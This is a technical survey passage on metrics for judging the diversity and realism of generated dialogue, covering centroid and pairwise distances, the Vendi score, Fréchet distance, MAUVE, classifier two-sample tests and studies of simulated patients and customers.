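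For dialogue, a general encoder with contrastive training is the sensible default, and a domain encoder should replace it only after it does better on expert-judged triplets from that kind of dialogue. BioClinicalBERT is a good starting point for a classifier of clinical notes, the kind of use Alsentzer and colleagues tested. But judging by the 51 tasks and the 0.841 baseline, averaging its word vectors and comparing the averages by cosine similarity works poorly.

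## Measuring diversity by distance from the centroid

The embeddings used to score realism can also be used to score diversity. Two common diversity scores are centroid distance, which is the average distance of the embeddings from their centroid, and mean pairwise distance, which is the average of one minus the cosine similarity over all pairs.

In *LLUMI*, Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026) trained models to write supportive replies to posts on r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts. They averaged the embeddings of all the replies from one source to get a centroid, and reported the replies' average cosine distance from it as "diversity". Tabarsi and colleagues instead used mean pairwise distance, and Liu's original Reddit study used the equivalent average similarity, where lower values mean more diversity.

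For embeddings of length 1, the score that compares each text with the average embedding is almost the same number as the score that compares it with every other text, so reporting both adds little evidence.

### Three formulas that depend on one length

Let e₁ to eₙ be the embeddings of n texts, each of length 1, and let m be their centroid. The average of eᵢ · m is m · m = |m|², by the same algebra as for the pool score. To get the cosine between a text and the centroid, divide eᵢ · m by |m|, the length of the centroid. Averaging over the set gives

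mean cosine distance to the centroid = 1 − |m|²/|m| = 1 − |m|

The squared straight-line distance from a text to the centroid is 1 − 2eᵢ · m + |m|², which averages to

mean squared distance to the centroid = 1 − 2|m|² + |m|² = 1 − |m|²

For the pairs, start with all n² dot products, including each embedding with itself. They add up to n²|m|². Taking away the n self-products, which are all 1, leaves n²|m|² − n, spread over n(n − 1) ordered pairs. So

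mean pairwise distance = 1 − (n²|m|² − n)/(n(n − 1)) = n(1 − |m|²)/(n − 1)

All three depend only on |m| and n, and they always rank sets of the same size in the same order. The three patient replies in the earlier example have |m| = 0.926, which gives 0.074, 0.142 and 0.213. The average unsquared distance, 0.34 for those replies, is the one common variant that |m| doesn't determine exactly. It can't exceed the square root of 1 − |m|², which is 0.38 here.

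The formulas apply to embeddings scaled to length 1 before averaging. Without this scaling, longer vectors count for more in the centroid, and the formulas hold only approximately.

The identity also reduces computation. Su and colleagues took 9.6 seconds to compute the mean pairwise distance of 10,000 texts by comparing about 50 million pairs, and about a hundredth of that time to compute a centroid measure. The mean pairwise distance can also be calculated from the centroid, and Liu and Shu used this shortcut to compute exact pairwise averages for all 6.06 million Reddit comments.

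### Two sets that a centroid can't tell apart

Suppose four simulated patients each say one sentence. In set A, two of them say "I can't sleep" and two say "My knee hurts", and the encoder gives these sentences a cosine of 0. In set B, the four patients say four different things, and every pair has a cosine of 1/3. Most people would call set B more diverse. Both centroids have |m|² = 0.5, so the centroid formulas can't separate the sets:

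| Measure | Set A: two sentences, each said twice | Set B: four different sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine distance to the centroid | 0.293 | 0.293 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Mean distance to the nearest neighbour | 0 | 0.667 |
| Vendi score | 2 | 3.46 |

The six pairs in set A have cosines of 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and the six in set B all have cosines of 1/3. Both sets average 1/3, and the first two rows show only this average.

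The third row is the average distance from each text to the most similar other text. Every sentence in set A has an exact copy, so the result is 0. The measure detects duplicates well but ignores everything else, so a set of 500 unrelated sentences, each appearing twice, also scores 0.

The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng proposed in 2023, estimates how many distinct items a set effectively contains. To compute it, put the cosines of all pairs in an n × n table, with 1s on the diagonal, and divide every entry by n. Then find the table's eigenvalues, written λ₁ to λₙ. Each eigenvalue is the share of the set that lies along one of n independent directions, and the shares add up to 1. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

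Vendi = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ)

Set A uses two directions equally, one for each distinct sentence, so its eigenvalues are 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0 and its score is 2. In set B, half of the total lies along the direction that all four sentences share, and the rest divides evenly over the three directions in which they differ. Its eigenvalues are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6, and its score is 3.46. Four identical sentences would score 1 and four unrelated ones would score 4, so set B scores below 4 because its sentences are somewhat alike.

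A related measure, Rényi kernel entropy, makes it easier to see why this works. In its usual form it needs only the average of the squared cosines. Squaring leaves the 1s in set A unchanged but shrinks each 1/3 in set B to 1/9, so exact copies count for more than mild resemblance. Converted to an effective number of items, as in the Vendi score, the result is 2 for set A and 3 for set B.

However, the "effective number" is not a count of anything a reader would recognize. *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software tool that computes 22 diversity measures, reports Vendi scores for recordings of people reading sentences aloud, using an encoder that captures the speaker's voice. Recordings by two speakers scored 12.6 and recordings by five scored 26.5. The scores are in the right order, but neither matches the number of speakers.

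The Vendi score also depends on the encoder's random-pair baseline, the cosine it typically gives two unrelated sentences. If an encoder gives every pair among 1,000 unrelated sentences a cosine of 0.9, one eigenvalue is about 0.9, the other 999 sum to about 0.1, and the score is about 2.8. With a baseline of 0, the same sentences would score 1,000.

### A benchmark of 21 measures

To find out which measures respond to variety, balance and disparity, Su and colleagues tested 21 of them in a study published in October 2026. They built collections of 10,000 items in which they could change one component at a time:

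| Component | What changed over five levels | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 categories | equal sizes, 10 broad groups |
| Balance | from equal sizes to one category holding half of the items | 50 categories, 10 broad groups |
| Disparity | 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 broad groups | 50 categories of equal size |

Disparity rises with the number of broad groups because 50 categories from 10 groups lie closer together than 50 categories from 50 groups. The researchers built each series twice, once from points they drew at random around chosen centres in a 384-dimensional space, and once from Wikipedia sentences they embedded with MiniLM. In the Wikipedia version, the categories are topics such as anthropology and the groups are broader domains such as the humanities.

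The researchers then ranked the five collections with each measure and calculated the rank correlation with the correct order, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 a reversed order. They averaged this correlation over five repetitions with different random draws, and counted a measure as good if it averaged at least 0.9 on all three components and varied little between repetitions. Six measures met this standard on the random points, including the Vendi score, Rényi kernel entropy and mean pairwise distance. None met it on the Wikipedia sentences, where the average correlation for mean pairwise distance was about half its value on the random points. The Vendi score averaged 0.77 on the sentences and nearest-neighbour distance 0.82. Graph Entropy had the highest average, 0.88.

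The benchmark's centroid measure, "Span", failed even on the random points. Span takes the 90th percentile of the distances to the centroid, rather than the average used by Kim and colleagues, to limit the influence of outliers. This would not help with sets A and B, where all four texts are equally far from the centroid and every percentile is therefore the same. The benchmark didn't include the ordinary average, but because every collection had 10,000 items, the identity implies that mean cosine distance to the centroid would have ranked the collections in exactly the same order as mean pairwise distance did.

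An idealized case helps to explain why that order is unreliable. Suppose that all items in a category are identical and that different categories are unrelated. Then |m|² is the sum of the squared shares of the categories, and the Vendi score depends on the same shares through their entropy:

| Collection | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 equal categories | 0.90 | 10 |
| 50 equal categories | 0.98 | 50 |
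| 50 categories, one with half the items and four more with 30% | 0.73 | 9.1 |

Multiplying the number of categories by five raises mean pairwise distance by only 0.08, since the distance is already close to its limit. In real text, noise can easily hide the smaller increases along the way. A very uneven distribution lowers the distance by 0.25, which is much easier to detect. This agrees with one of the researchers' checks, in which mean pairwise distance under an E5 encoder tracked balance well but variety poorly. It tracked both poorly under MiniLM and both reasonably well under a third encoder, so the idealized case can't fully explain the results.

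Su and colleagues' first recommendation is "Do not use Mean Pairwise Distance". They suggest nearest-neighbour distance for variety and Graph Entropy for balance. For disparity, which was the hardest property for every family of measures to capture, they suggest the total length of the shortest network of links connecting all the texts. For a single overall measure, they recommend Graph Entropy, then the Vendi score.

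Graph Entropy, their preferred metric, has a weakness that matters for generated dialogue. It takes each text's distances to all the others, divides them by their sum, and computes the entropy of the resulting shares. Dividing by the sum removes the scale, so four nearly identical sentences, with a cosine of 0.99 between every pair, get exactly the same score as set B. The benchmark couldn't reveal this because every collection in it contained at least ten separate topics. Dialogue researchers commonly worry that a language model will give a hundred patients slightly different versions of one reply, and Graph Entropy could miss this completely.

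Distance to a centroid measures diversity much better with more than one centroid. Cluster inertia sorts the texts into 200 clusters and adds up the squared distances from each text to its cluster's centroid. It averaged 0.85 on the Wikipedia sentences. With two clusters instead of 200, set A would score 0 and set B 1.33.

The benchmark tests only the order of collections, not the size of the differences between them. It also uses encyclopedia sentences of 100 to 300 characters, while many patient replies are three words long. One of the researchers checked 750 of the sentences by hand and found that 17.9% were not about their topic. These off-topic sentences were spread fairly evenly over the levels, so they probably lowered most of the correlations without favouring any level.

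### Why Liu and Shu recommend nearly the same number

Liu and Shu advise researchers to use measures such as the squared distance of each text to the centroid of its group, computed separately for texts of similar length. The average of these squared distances is 1 − |m|², which equals (n − 1)/n times the mean pairwise distance. For 1,000 texts, the average and the mean pairwise distance differ by only 0.1%, so two papers from autumn 2026 contain opposite advice on whether to use nearly the same measure.

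Liu and Shu's reasons come partly from their re-analysis of the short-story experiment that Doshi and Hauser published in 2024. Doshi and Hauser found that stories by writers who had first seen one story idea from a language model were more similar to one another, by 0.56 standard deviations, than stories by writers working alone. Liu and Shu embedded the 293 stories again with DeBERTa, BGE and mpnet, and found the effect with all three, at 0.29 to 0.50 standard deviations on the original measure.

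They then applied a common correction for the narrow cone, subtracting the average embedding of all the stories from each story's embedding (centring) and rescaling the results to length 1 (renormalizing). The effect changed sign for every encoder, to between −0.23 and −0.39 standard deviations. By this measure, the language model's ideas had made the stories more varied.

Renormalizing causes the reversal, since centring alone moves all the points by the same amount and leaves the distances between them unchanged. Suppose two stories written with the model's help lie 0.1 from the overall average, on opposite sides of it, so they are 0.2 apart. Two stories by unaided writers lie 0.5 from the average, in directions at right angles to each other, so they are 0.71 apart. After renormalizing, all four are at distance 1 from the average. The first pair is now 2 apart and the second only 1.41,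 so the pair that was closer together looks more diverse.

The real stories had this pattern. The assisted stories lay nearer to the overall average, partly because two thirds of the stories behind that average came from the assisted groups. When Liu and Shu measured each story's squared distance to the centroid of the other stories in its group, without renormalizing, the effect was 0.29 to 0.52 standard deviations. For a group of n stories, this distance averages n/(n − 1) times the mean pairwise distance. The assisted stories were also 10 to 17% longer. With length controlled, the effect under DeBERTa was still 0.21 standard deviations, but the evidence for it was weaker (p = 0.06).

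The two papers disagree less than their advice suggests because they address different questions. Su and colleagues ask whether a measure responds when a collection covers more topics, covers them more evenly, or covers topics that are further apart. Mean pairwise distance detects these changes poorly in real text. Liu and Shu ask whether a difference in overall spread between two groups is real or comes from the way a researcher processed the embeddings. Mean pairwise distance is useful for that question because a shift shared by all the texts doesn't change it.

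In research on simulated patients, mean pairwise distance is suited to testing whether the patients are on average more alike than real ones, since this concerns overall spread. Testing whether they have as many kinds of complaint as real patients requires a measure of variety: the Vendi score, nearest-neighbour distance, or a list of complaints. Liu and Shu's precautions are still needed with the Vendi score, which behaved like the centred and renormalized measure in their Reddit data.

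### Irrelevant text counts as diversity

None of these measures checks whether a text belongs in the set. In a test of the emb-diversity tool, Su and colleagues started with 1,000 lines of news and then mixed in other sources, keeping the total at 1,000 and the lines at similar lengths:

| Sources | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| News | 0.812 | 90 |
| News and scientific abstracts | 0.917 | 138 |
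| The same plus GitHub | 0.941 | 179 |
| The same plus YouTube | 0.952 | 203 |

The researchers count this as correct behaviour, and for a general collection of text it is. But a set of patient interviews would also score higher if some of the patients' replies were software documentation. Suppose a large set has |m|² = 0.5 and a tenth of its replies are replaced with texts unrelated to the rest or to each other. Then |m|² falls to 0.9² × 0.5 = 0.405 and, by the identity, mean pairwise distance rises from 0.50 to about 0.60, an increase of almost a fifth.

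In *SimAI*, a study of simulated psychotherapy patients, Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) have each simulator play the same patient four times from a profile of two to five sentences, talking to the same artificial therapist about the same list of topics. They compute the nearest-neighbour distance within each topic, so a simulator can't raise its score by changing the subject. They then multiply the average distance by the share of replies that contain information, which penalizes simulators that often say nothing useful. Separately, GPT-5 rates how well each conversation fits the profile.

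The researchers' own simulator scored highest on diversity, at 0.392, and 0.941 out of 1 on fit to the profile. Two rivals fitted the profile better, at 0.994 and 0.972, but varied less, a trade-off that the diversity score alone doesn't show. In the researchers' checks, the score fell as they fixed more details of the profile in advance, and it was always higher for conversations from different profiles than for conversations from the same one. This is good evidence that the score measures variation between patients. It doesn't show that 0.392 is the right amount, because the study has no figure for how much real patients who fit the same short profile differ.

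### Sample size and the choice of unit

The number of texts affects these measures differently. Mean pairwise distance, averaged over many random samples, is the same whatever the sample size. Squared centroid distance is on average (n − 1)/n of its true value, so it is 25% too low for four texts and 3% too low for 30, because each text pulls the centroid towards itself. Nearest-neighbour distance tends to shrink as a set grows, since a larger set is more likely to contain a close match for each text. The Vendi score tends to rise, and so does Graph Entropy, because Graph Entropy is a sum over all texts.

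A researcher who uses the Vendi score to compare 10,000 generated replies with 600 human ones would probably find the generated replies more diverse, even if the same people had written both sets. To correct for the difference in sample size, the researcher can draw 600 generated replies at random, score them, repeat this many times, and report the average and range.

It also matters whose texts form the pairs. Suppose the four sentences in set A come from two speakers. If one speaker says "I can't sleep" twice and the other says "My knee hurts" twice, all the variation lies between speakers. If each speaker says both sentences once, all the variation lies within speakers. The mean pairwise distance across all four sentences is 0.667 in both cases.

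Squared centroid distance has the advantage that its average over all replies splits exactly into two parts. The first is the average squared distance from each reply to its own speaker's centroid. The second is the average squared distance from each speaker's centroid to the overall centroid, weighted by how many replies the speaker gave. Only the second part shows whether a simulator produces different people. In the first arrangement of set A the two parts are 0 and 0.5, and in the second arrangement they are 0.5 and 0.

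Uneven contributions can make diversity appear to change over time. Liu and Shu found that conservatives' comments became less alike between 2019–20 and 2021–22, even after controlling for length. Less than a third of that change came from unrelated comments growing more different. The rest came from a few prolific authors and busy threads becoming less dominant. One talkative simulated user could similarly skew the measured diversity of generated dialogue. Averaging each user's replies into a single embedding before measuring diversity prevents this.

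### The human level as the target

Treating the highest score as the best makes sense in the research where some of these measures come from. Su and colleagues trace Span and several other measures to a 2021 study by Cox and others, in which members of the public wrote messages to encourage exercise. Cox (2024), in *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging*, explains that people asked for ideas often write the same ones, so a system called Directed Diversity used embeddings to pick varied examples to show them. Duplicate messages were unhelpful in that study, so a wider spread was an improvement, whereas simulated patients should repeat one another about as often as real patients do.

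In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the human level of diversity as the reference. They had 530 people from 52 countries talk with four chatbots in each of four settings: any subject, personal values, a controversial subject, and emotional wellbeing. They then had GPT-4o play each participant in the same settings, based on their demographic details and what they had written about their values and how a chatbot should behave. They embedded the users' messages and computed the cosine distance between every pair of users in the same setting.

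The real users were far more varied. Kirk and colleagues compared the two distributions of distances with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D, the largest gap between the shares of the two groups that fall below any one value. D was above 0.90 in all four settings, so in each setting there is some distance below which the share of simulated pairs exceeds the share of human pairs by more than 90 percentage points. The p-values, all below 0.001, add little because 530 people form about 140,000 pairs, and pairs that share a person are not independent.

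Comparing whole distributions can also reveal differences that the average misses. The distances in set A are each 0 or 1, and those in set B are all 0.667. The two sets have equal means, but D between them is 0.67.

The gap was widest for emotional wellbeing, where the real conversations varied most and the simulated ones stayed tightly clustered. A developer who used these simulated users to test a mental health chatbot would cover only a narrow range of people. Part of the gap may come from length, since the simulated messages were wordier, but the subjects also differed. Simulated users dominated groups of conversations about remote work, work–life balance and universal basic income. Only real users brought up abortion, immigration to the UK, or events more recent than GPT-4o's training data. The simulated users also varied less from one setting to the next than the people they imitated.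 Kirk and colleagues tested one model with a fairly simple prompt, so these results don't set a limit on what better simulators can do.

The human reference level depends on the encoder. Su and colleagues used the emb-diversity tool to compare about 800 human essays with essays that language models had written on the same topics. With an encoder for meaning, the mean pairwise distance was 0.825 for the human essays and 0.824 for the generated ones, and the Vendi scores differed slightly, at 89.0 and 83.8. With an encoder for style, the mean pairwise distances were 0.348 and 0.089. The generated essays were about as varied in meaning as the human ones but much more uniform in style.

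Generated text can also have a higher centroid distance than human text. In the study by Kim and colleagues, replies from Reddit users had a distance of 0.347, compared with 0.468 for GPT-5-nano and 0.504 for the researchers' final model. They present the higher figure as greater linguistic diversity, but the final model also reused its own words within a reply more than any other source and wrote much more formally than the Reddit users. In a second test, on improving existing comments, the human score was 0.165, compared with 0.434 for GPT-5-nano.

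Those two human figures come from the same forum and differ by 0.182, which is more than any model differed from the Reddit users in the first test. The human replies averaged 215 words in the first test and 33 in the second. A human figure is therefore a usable target only for texts of similar length, written for the same task. A researcher can split the human texts in half at random many times and score each half to see how much the human figure varies by chance. A generated set of the same size should score within that range.

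## Comparing whole sets of real and generated dialogue

Generated dialogue resembles a real population when it has a similar mix of speaking styles. Suppose half of a clinic's patients answer in one word and the other half tell long stories. A generator that makes every patient moderately talkative matches the average, but no real patient talks that way. Averaged cosine similarities can't detect this error, because the pool score depends only on the two centroids and the matched score is higher for replies near the middle of what people might have said.

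Testing the claim requires comparing distributions, meaning how often each kind of text occurs in each set. The researcher treats the human texts as a sample from a distribution P and the generated texts as a sample from a distribution Q, then estimates the gap between P and Q.

### The classifier two-sample test

The most direct method is to train a program to tell the two sets apart and see how well it does:

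1. Take equal numbers of human and generated texts and label each one.
2. Split them at random into a training part and a test part, keeping turns from the same conversation together.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the labels.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.

Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. The total variation distance (TV) between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any group of texts, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. No classifier can be right more often than 1/2 + TV/2, so an accuracy of 80% shows, apart from sampling error, that the distance is at least 0.6. A low accuracy does not show that the distance is small, since a stronger classifier or more training text might find a larger difference.

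Training a classifier to tell real dialogue from generated dialogue avoids several faults of averaged cosines. It can easily detect a thousand copies of one vague reply, and if it reads the text, it can use an "um" or a missing comma that barely changes an embedding. But its accuracy doesn't show how the two sets differ, and it may be using something irrelevant, such as a date format that appears only in the human files. *SimEval-IR* therefore runs four extra classifiers on its search sessions. One uses only a record of which data fields are present, one uses only statistics on the sequence of actions, one uses everything except session length, and one is trained on shuffled labels. If the data-field or shuffled-label classifier does clearly better than chance, the toolkit discards the main result. Researchers can run the same checks on dialogue, where the length check is especially important.

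### Fréchet distance

The Fréchet distance compares the centroids and the spreads of two sets of embeddings. *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* (2019) applied it to embeddings from BERT. It treats each set as a Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve:

d² = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + Tr(Σ_P + Σ_Q − 2(Σ_P Σ_Q)^½)

Here μ is a set's centroid, Σ is its covariance matrix, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The covariance matrix describes how widely the embeddings vary in each direction. In one dimension, with standard deviations σ, the formula reduces to (μ_P − μ_Q)² + (σ_P − σ_Q)². The distance increases when the generated set's centroid is further from the real set's, and when the generated embeddings vary too little or too much.

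The Fréchet distance corrects the main fault of the pool score. In the earlier example with a human centroid of length 0.5, the pool score gave a better score to a thousand copies of the most generic reply than to real human replies. The squared Fréchet distance is 1.0 for the repeated reply, with 0.25 from the difference in centres and 0.75 from the missing spread. It is 0 for a generator that reproduces the human mix.

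The Gaussian assumption creates a new problem, because two sets with very different distributions can have a Fréchet distance of 0. If half of the clinic's patients give one-word answers and score −1 on a scale, and the other half tell stories and score +1, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. A set of generated patients that follows a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation has most of its patients near the middle, but its Fréchet distance from the clinic's set is still 0.

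Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Dialogue Systems with Distribution Distances*, tested the measure on six collections of dialogue-system output that people had rated for quality. They embedded each reply together with the message it answers, so a reply that ignores the message can affect the score. With RoBERTa embeddings, the rank correlation between the distance and the systems' ratings ranged from 0.80 to 1.00. With BERT it ranged from 0.40 to 1.00, and on one collection it was 0.40 with BERT and 1.00 with RoBERTa. Xiang and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa's embeddings are closer to Gaussian, which a statistical test weakly supported. The raters judged quality, so these correlations don't show that the distance tracks realism.

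The effect of text length also remains. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) reports that the distance can be sensitive to sentence length and compares only models whose sentence lengths match the data. Small samples are another problem. For embeddings of 768 numbers, the covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct entries, far too many to estimate from a few dozen interviews. The distance between two random halves of the human set shows how much of a result is sampling error. Values from different papers may not be comparable because the formulas vary. For example, Xiang and colleagues print the first term without the square.

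### MAUVE

Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, avoid the Gaussian assumption by sorting texts into clusters and counting. Their method has five steps:

1. Embed all the human and generated texts with a language model.
2. Cluster the embeddings of both sets together, into 500 clusters by default.
3. Count the share of each set that falls in each cluster. These shares stand in for P and Q.
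4. Mix the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, and compute the divergences KL(Q‖R) and KL(P‖R) for many values of λ between 0 and 1.
5. Plot exp(−5·KL(Q‖R)) against exp(−5·KL(P‖R)) and take the area under the curve.

The result lies between 0 and 1, and it is 1 when the real and generated dialogue have identical shares in every cluster. KL(Q‖R) is the sum of Q·log(Q/R) over the clusters. It is large when the generator often writes text that is rare in the mixture, while KL(P‖R) is large when the generator misses things people say. Comparing against the mixture keeps both finite. For example, half of the clinic's patients might fall into a one-word cluster and half into a story cluster, while the generator writes only one-word replies. KL(P‖Q) is then infinite, because Q gives the stories no probability. Against an even mixture, KL(Q‖R) is 0.29 and KL(P‖R) is 0.14.

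Pillutla and colleagues tested MAUVE on text from GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Across eight combinations of model size and sampling method, MAUVE's ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with crowd workers' ranking of how human-like the text was. MAUVE's score also correctly fell as GPT-2's continuations grew longer and drifted off topic, while the Fréchet distance incorrectly improved. These results may not carry over to today's generated dialogue, which differs from human dialogue in subtler ways.

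MAUVE's ranking hardly changed when Pillutla and colleagues replaced GPT-2's embeddings with RoBERTa's. But in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022) argue that MAUVE works mainly because of its clustering, not for the reason its inventors thought. They found that older divergences may do even better on the same clusters, which makes MAUVE's special curve unnecessary. The encoder decides which texts share a cluster, so if it puts "Yes, a bit" and "No, not really" together, MAUVE can't distinguish a clinic where most patients have a fever from one where few do.

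MAUVE also needs a lot of text. Pillutla and colleagues used 5,000 generated texts per set-up. A study with about 1,000 replies would have two per cluster, and MAUVE would probably score two halves of the study's human set as different. Such a study should use fewer clusters and report the score between the two human halves.

### Precision and coverage

A generator can write things people don't say, or fail to write things they do say, and a single score doesn't show which error it made. To score the two errors separately, researchers usually draw a ball around the embedding of each human text, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest human neighbour. Precision is the share of generated texts that fall inside at least one ball, and coverage is the share of balls that contain at least one generated text. For example, a thousand copies of one human reply would have a precision of 100% and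 a coverage close to zero.

Researchers often lose this information again by combining the scores into one number. The generator that writes only one-word replies has perfect precision and covers half of the human text. A generator that divides its output equally among one-word replies, stories, lectures and lists covers all of the human text, but half of its output is unlike anything patients say. The combined precision-recall score that Xiang and colleagues use, which is computed from shares like MAUVE's, gives both generators 0.67. MAUVE also gives them equal scores, because swapping the two kinds of error flips its curve without changing the area under it.

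Coverage has a target that doesn't depend on the encoder. If both sets come from the same population and have the same size, each of a human text's nearest neighbours is equally likely to be human or generated. The ball around that text then contains no generated text with probability 1/2^k, so coverage should be about 97% for k = 5.

Generic text can still be a problem, though. In the example with |m| = 0.5, the average squared distance between two human replies is 1.5, but the most generic reply has an average squared distance of only 1.0 from them. If the references are spread so thinly that few have close neighbours, one generic reply can lie inside nearly every ball and score well on both measures. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) found another problem in web text. Restricting a language model to its likelier words is supposed to make its text more human-like and less diverse,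 but precision and recall showed the opposite.

For large samples from that same example, the methods compare as follows:

| Generated set | Pool score | Squared Fréchet distance | MAUVE | Best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New replies in the human mix | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| The most generic reply, 1,000 times | 0.50 | 1.0 | near 0 | near 100% |
| One typical human reply, 1,000 times | 0.25 | 1.5 | near 0 | near 100% |
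| Exact copies of all the references | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 50% |

The first and last rows are identical, so none of these methods detects copying. The protection is the same as for cosine scores.

### Simulated customers and 333 votes

Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, scored the same simulators with an embedding measure, a classifier test and human votes. Their data were conversations between customers and support staff at a telecommunications company, averaging 20 turns. They trained six language models of at most a billion parameters on 87,677 conversations and kept 4,871 for testing. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of the customer's role and the assistant's role in each conversation. It also served as a baseline, receiving the descriptions as instructions without being trained on the conversations.

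The researchers tested the simulators on single turns and on whole conversations. For single turns, a simulator received a real conversation up to some point and wrote the customer's next message. For whole conversations, each model played both customer and assistant. The researchers trained the classifier, a small multilingual language model called mmBERT, separately for each simulator.

| Simulator | BERTScore, turns | Classifier accuracy, turns | Classifier accuracy, conversations | Rating for realism by people |
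|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 270M | 0.84 | 0.636 | 0.986 | 947 |
| Qwen Instruct, 0.5B | 0.86 | 0.779 | 0.977 | 1103 |
| Llama, 1B | 0.86 | 0.800 | 0.998 | 992 |
| Qwen Base, 0.5B | 0.86 | 0.860 | 0.994 | – |
| SmolLM2, 360M | 0.85 | 0.880 | 0.998 | – |
| SmolLM2, 135M | 0.85 | 0.889 | 0.998 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.85 | 0.929 | 1.000 | 845 |
| Real conversations | – | – | – | 1111 |

BERTScore is a matched score that pairs words in the generated and real messages by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. It stays between 0.84 and 0.86 for every simulator, while the classifier's accuracy on the same turns ranges from 0.636 to 0.929. Gemma, the simulator that was hardest for the classifier to detect, has the lowest BERTScore. Veyret and colleagues think this is because Gemma's messages vary more, which takes them further from the one message the customer sent.

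For the human evaluation, 16 volunteers from the company read pairs of conversations without knowing where they came from and chose the more realistic one. The researchers converted the 333 votes into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. GPT-4o-mini came last. The real conversations scored only 8 points higher than Qwen Instruct's, which predicts that the real one would win 51% of the time. When the researchers resampled the votes 1,000 times, the real conversations ranked higher in 59% of the samples. Yet the classifier correctly identified 97.7% of the texts when separating these two kinds of conversation.

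The near-tie is weak evidence that people can't tell the difference. The ten possible pairings received about 33 votes each on average, and an even split among 33 votes is compatible with a true preference from about 33% to 67%. The votes give stronger evidence about GPT-4o-mini, which ranked below every other source in all the resamples. As a judge, though, GPT-4o-mini gave its own simulated customers 4.98 out of 5 for coherence and the real customers 4.52.

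Testing single turns isn't enough, because in a whole conversation a simulator has to build on its own earlier messages. Gemma's turns were the hardest to detect, but the volunteers ranked its conversations below those of Qwen and Llama. Testing whole conversations also has a weakness, because an unrealistic assistant can reveal that a conversation is generated. When Qwen Instruct played the customer and GPT-4o-mini the assistant, the classifier was right every time.

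### When only a classifier notices

Part of the gap between 97.7% and the near-tie comes from combining small clues across turns. The classifier was right on 77.9% of Qwen Instruct's single turns. If it judged nine customer turns independently with that accuracy, a majority vote would be right 97% of the time. Real turns aren't independent, but the calculation shows that a classifier can be accurate on whole conversations even when no single turn looks strange.

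Spelling and politeness don't explain much of the difference between real and simulated conversations. Veyret and colleagues also trained a simpler classifier that counts words and short phrases, then retrained it after another model had translated everything into polite English. Its accuracy on Qwen Instruct's conversations fell only from 0.975 to 0.961. The simulated conversations must therefore differ in what the speakers mention or how often, unless the translation preserved some trace of the source. Volunteers who see two conversations at a time can't notice that one problem or solution comes up too often across thousands of conversations.

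The two results are compatible, and how much the difference matters depends on what is claimed about the simulated conversations and how they are used. An accuracy of 0.977 implies a total variation distance of at least 0.95, so the simulated conversations do not have the same distribution as the real ones. This may not matter to a person who practises with one simulated customer. But if the conversations are used to train another model, that model could learn a skewed mix even though each conversation looks fine.

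Classifier accuracy doesn't reliably show whether a simulator is good or bad for testing chatbots. *SimEval-IR* describes two simulators of search engine users that a classifier separated from real users about equally well, with scores of 0.910 and 0.919 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. One ranked search systems much as a trusted evaluator did, with a rank correlation of 0.82. The other reached only 0.07 because it ignored whether the results were relevant. Across all the simulators in the paper, the Fréchet distance predicted this agreement better than the classifier did, but only moderately, with a correlation of −0.40. *SimulatorArena* tests simulators more directly by comparing people's ratings of an assistant after real conversations with the ratings it receives after simulated ones.

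### Features that a reader can name

A classifier or a distance can show that two sets differ, but a developer also needs to know what to change. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated and human patients with depression on features that a clinician would recognize: message length, lexical diversity, positive or negative emotion, signs of depression such as the words "always" and "never", and the patient's progress from a stuck story towards a new understanding of it. It tests seven language models, each with two methods of simulating patients.

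Human patients wrote 18 words per message on average, and the simulators wrote between 64 and 319. More than 40% of the human patients kept telling a stuck story throughout the first 16 turns, while the simulated ones mostly moved on by about the third. Simulated patients also went from negative to positive emotion quickly, in much the same way as one another, and almost never sent a neutral message. Their lexical diversity was higher and varied less from patient to patient. An average cosine similarity would show none of these differences, and a classifier would detect them without identifying which feature was responsible.

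Each feature gets a similarity score from 0 to 100. The length score is the average of two percentages, one for word count and one for sentence length, each effectively the smaller value divided by the larger. For example, 18 words against 64 gives 28. For lexical diversity, the researchers rescale the results so that the worst simulator in the comparison gets 0. Adding a worse one would therefore raise the other simulators' scores. Because the overall ranking averages the feature scores, it depends partly on which simulators are compared.

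Twenty mental health professionals compared pairs of simulated conversations, and their majority choice matched the benchmark's ranking 92% of the time. Hoang and colleagues used only pairs at least four ranks apart out of 14, so the result supports the broad order but not the order of neighbouring ranks. The human reference consists of acted and crowdsourced conversations, which may differ from those of patients in treatment.

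The realsim framework of Liu and colleagues covers more kinds of conversation. Its eight dimensions are intent, feedback, emotion, personal details, knowledge, length, linguistic style and errors. For dimensions with categories, such as feedback, it computes the total variation distance between the category shares in the real and simulated sets. For counts, such as words, it uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount the counts in one set would have to change to match those in the other.

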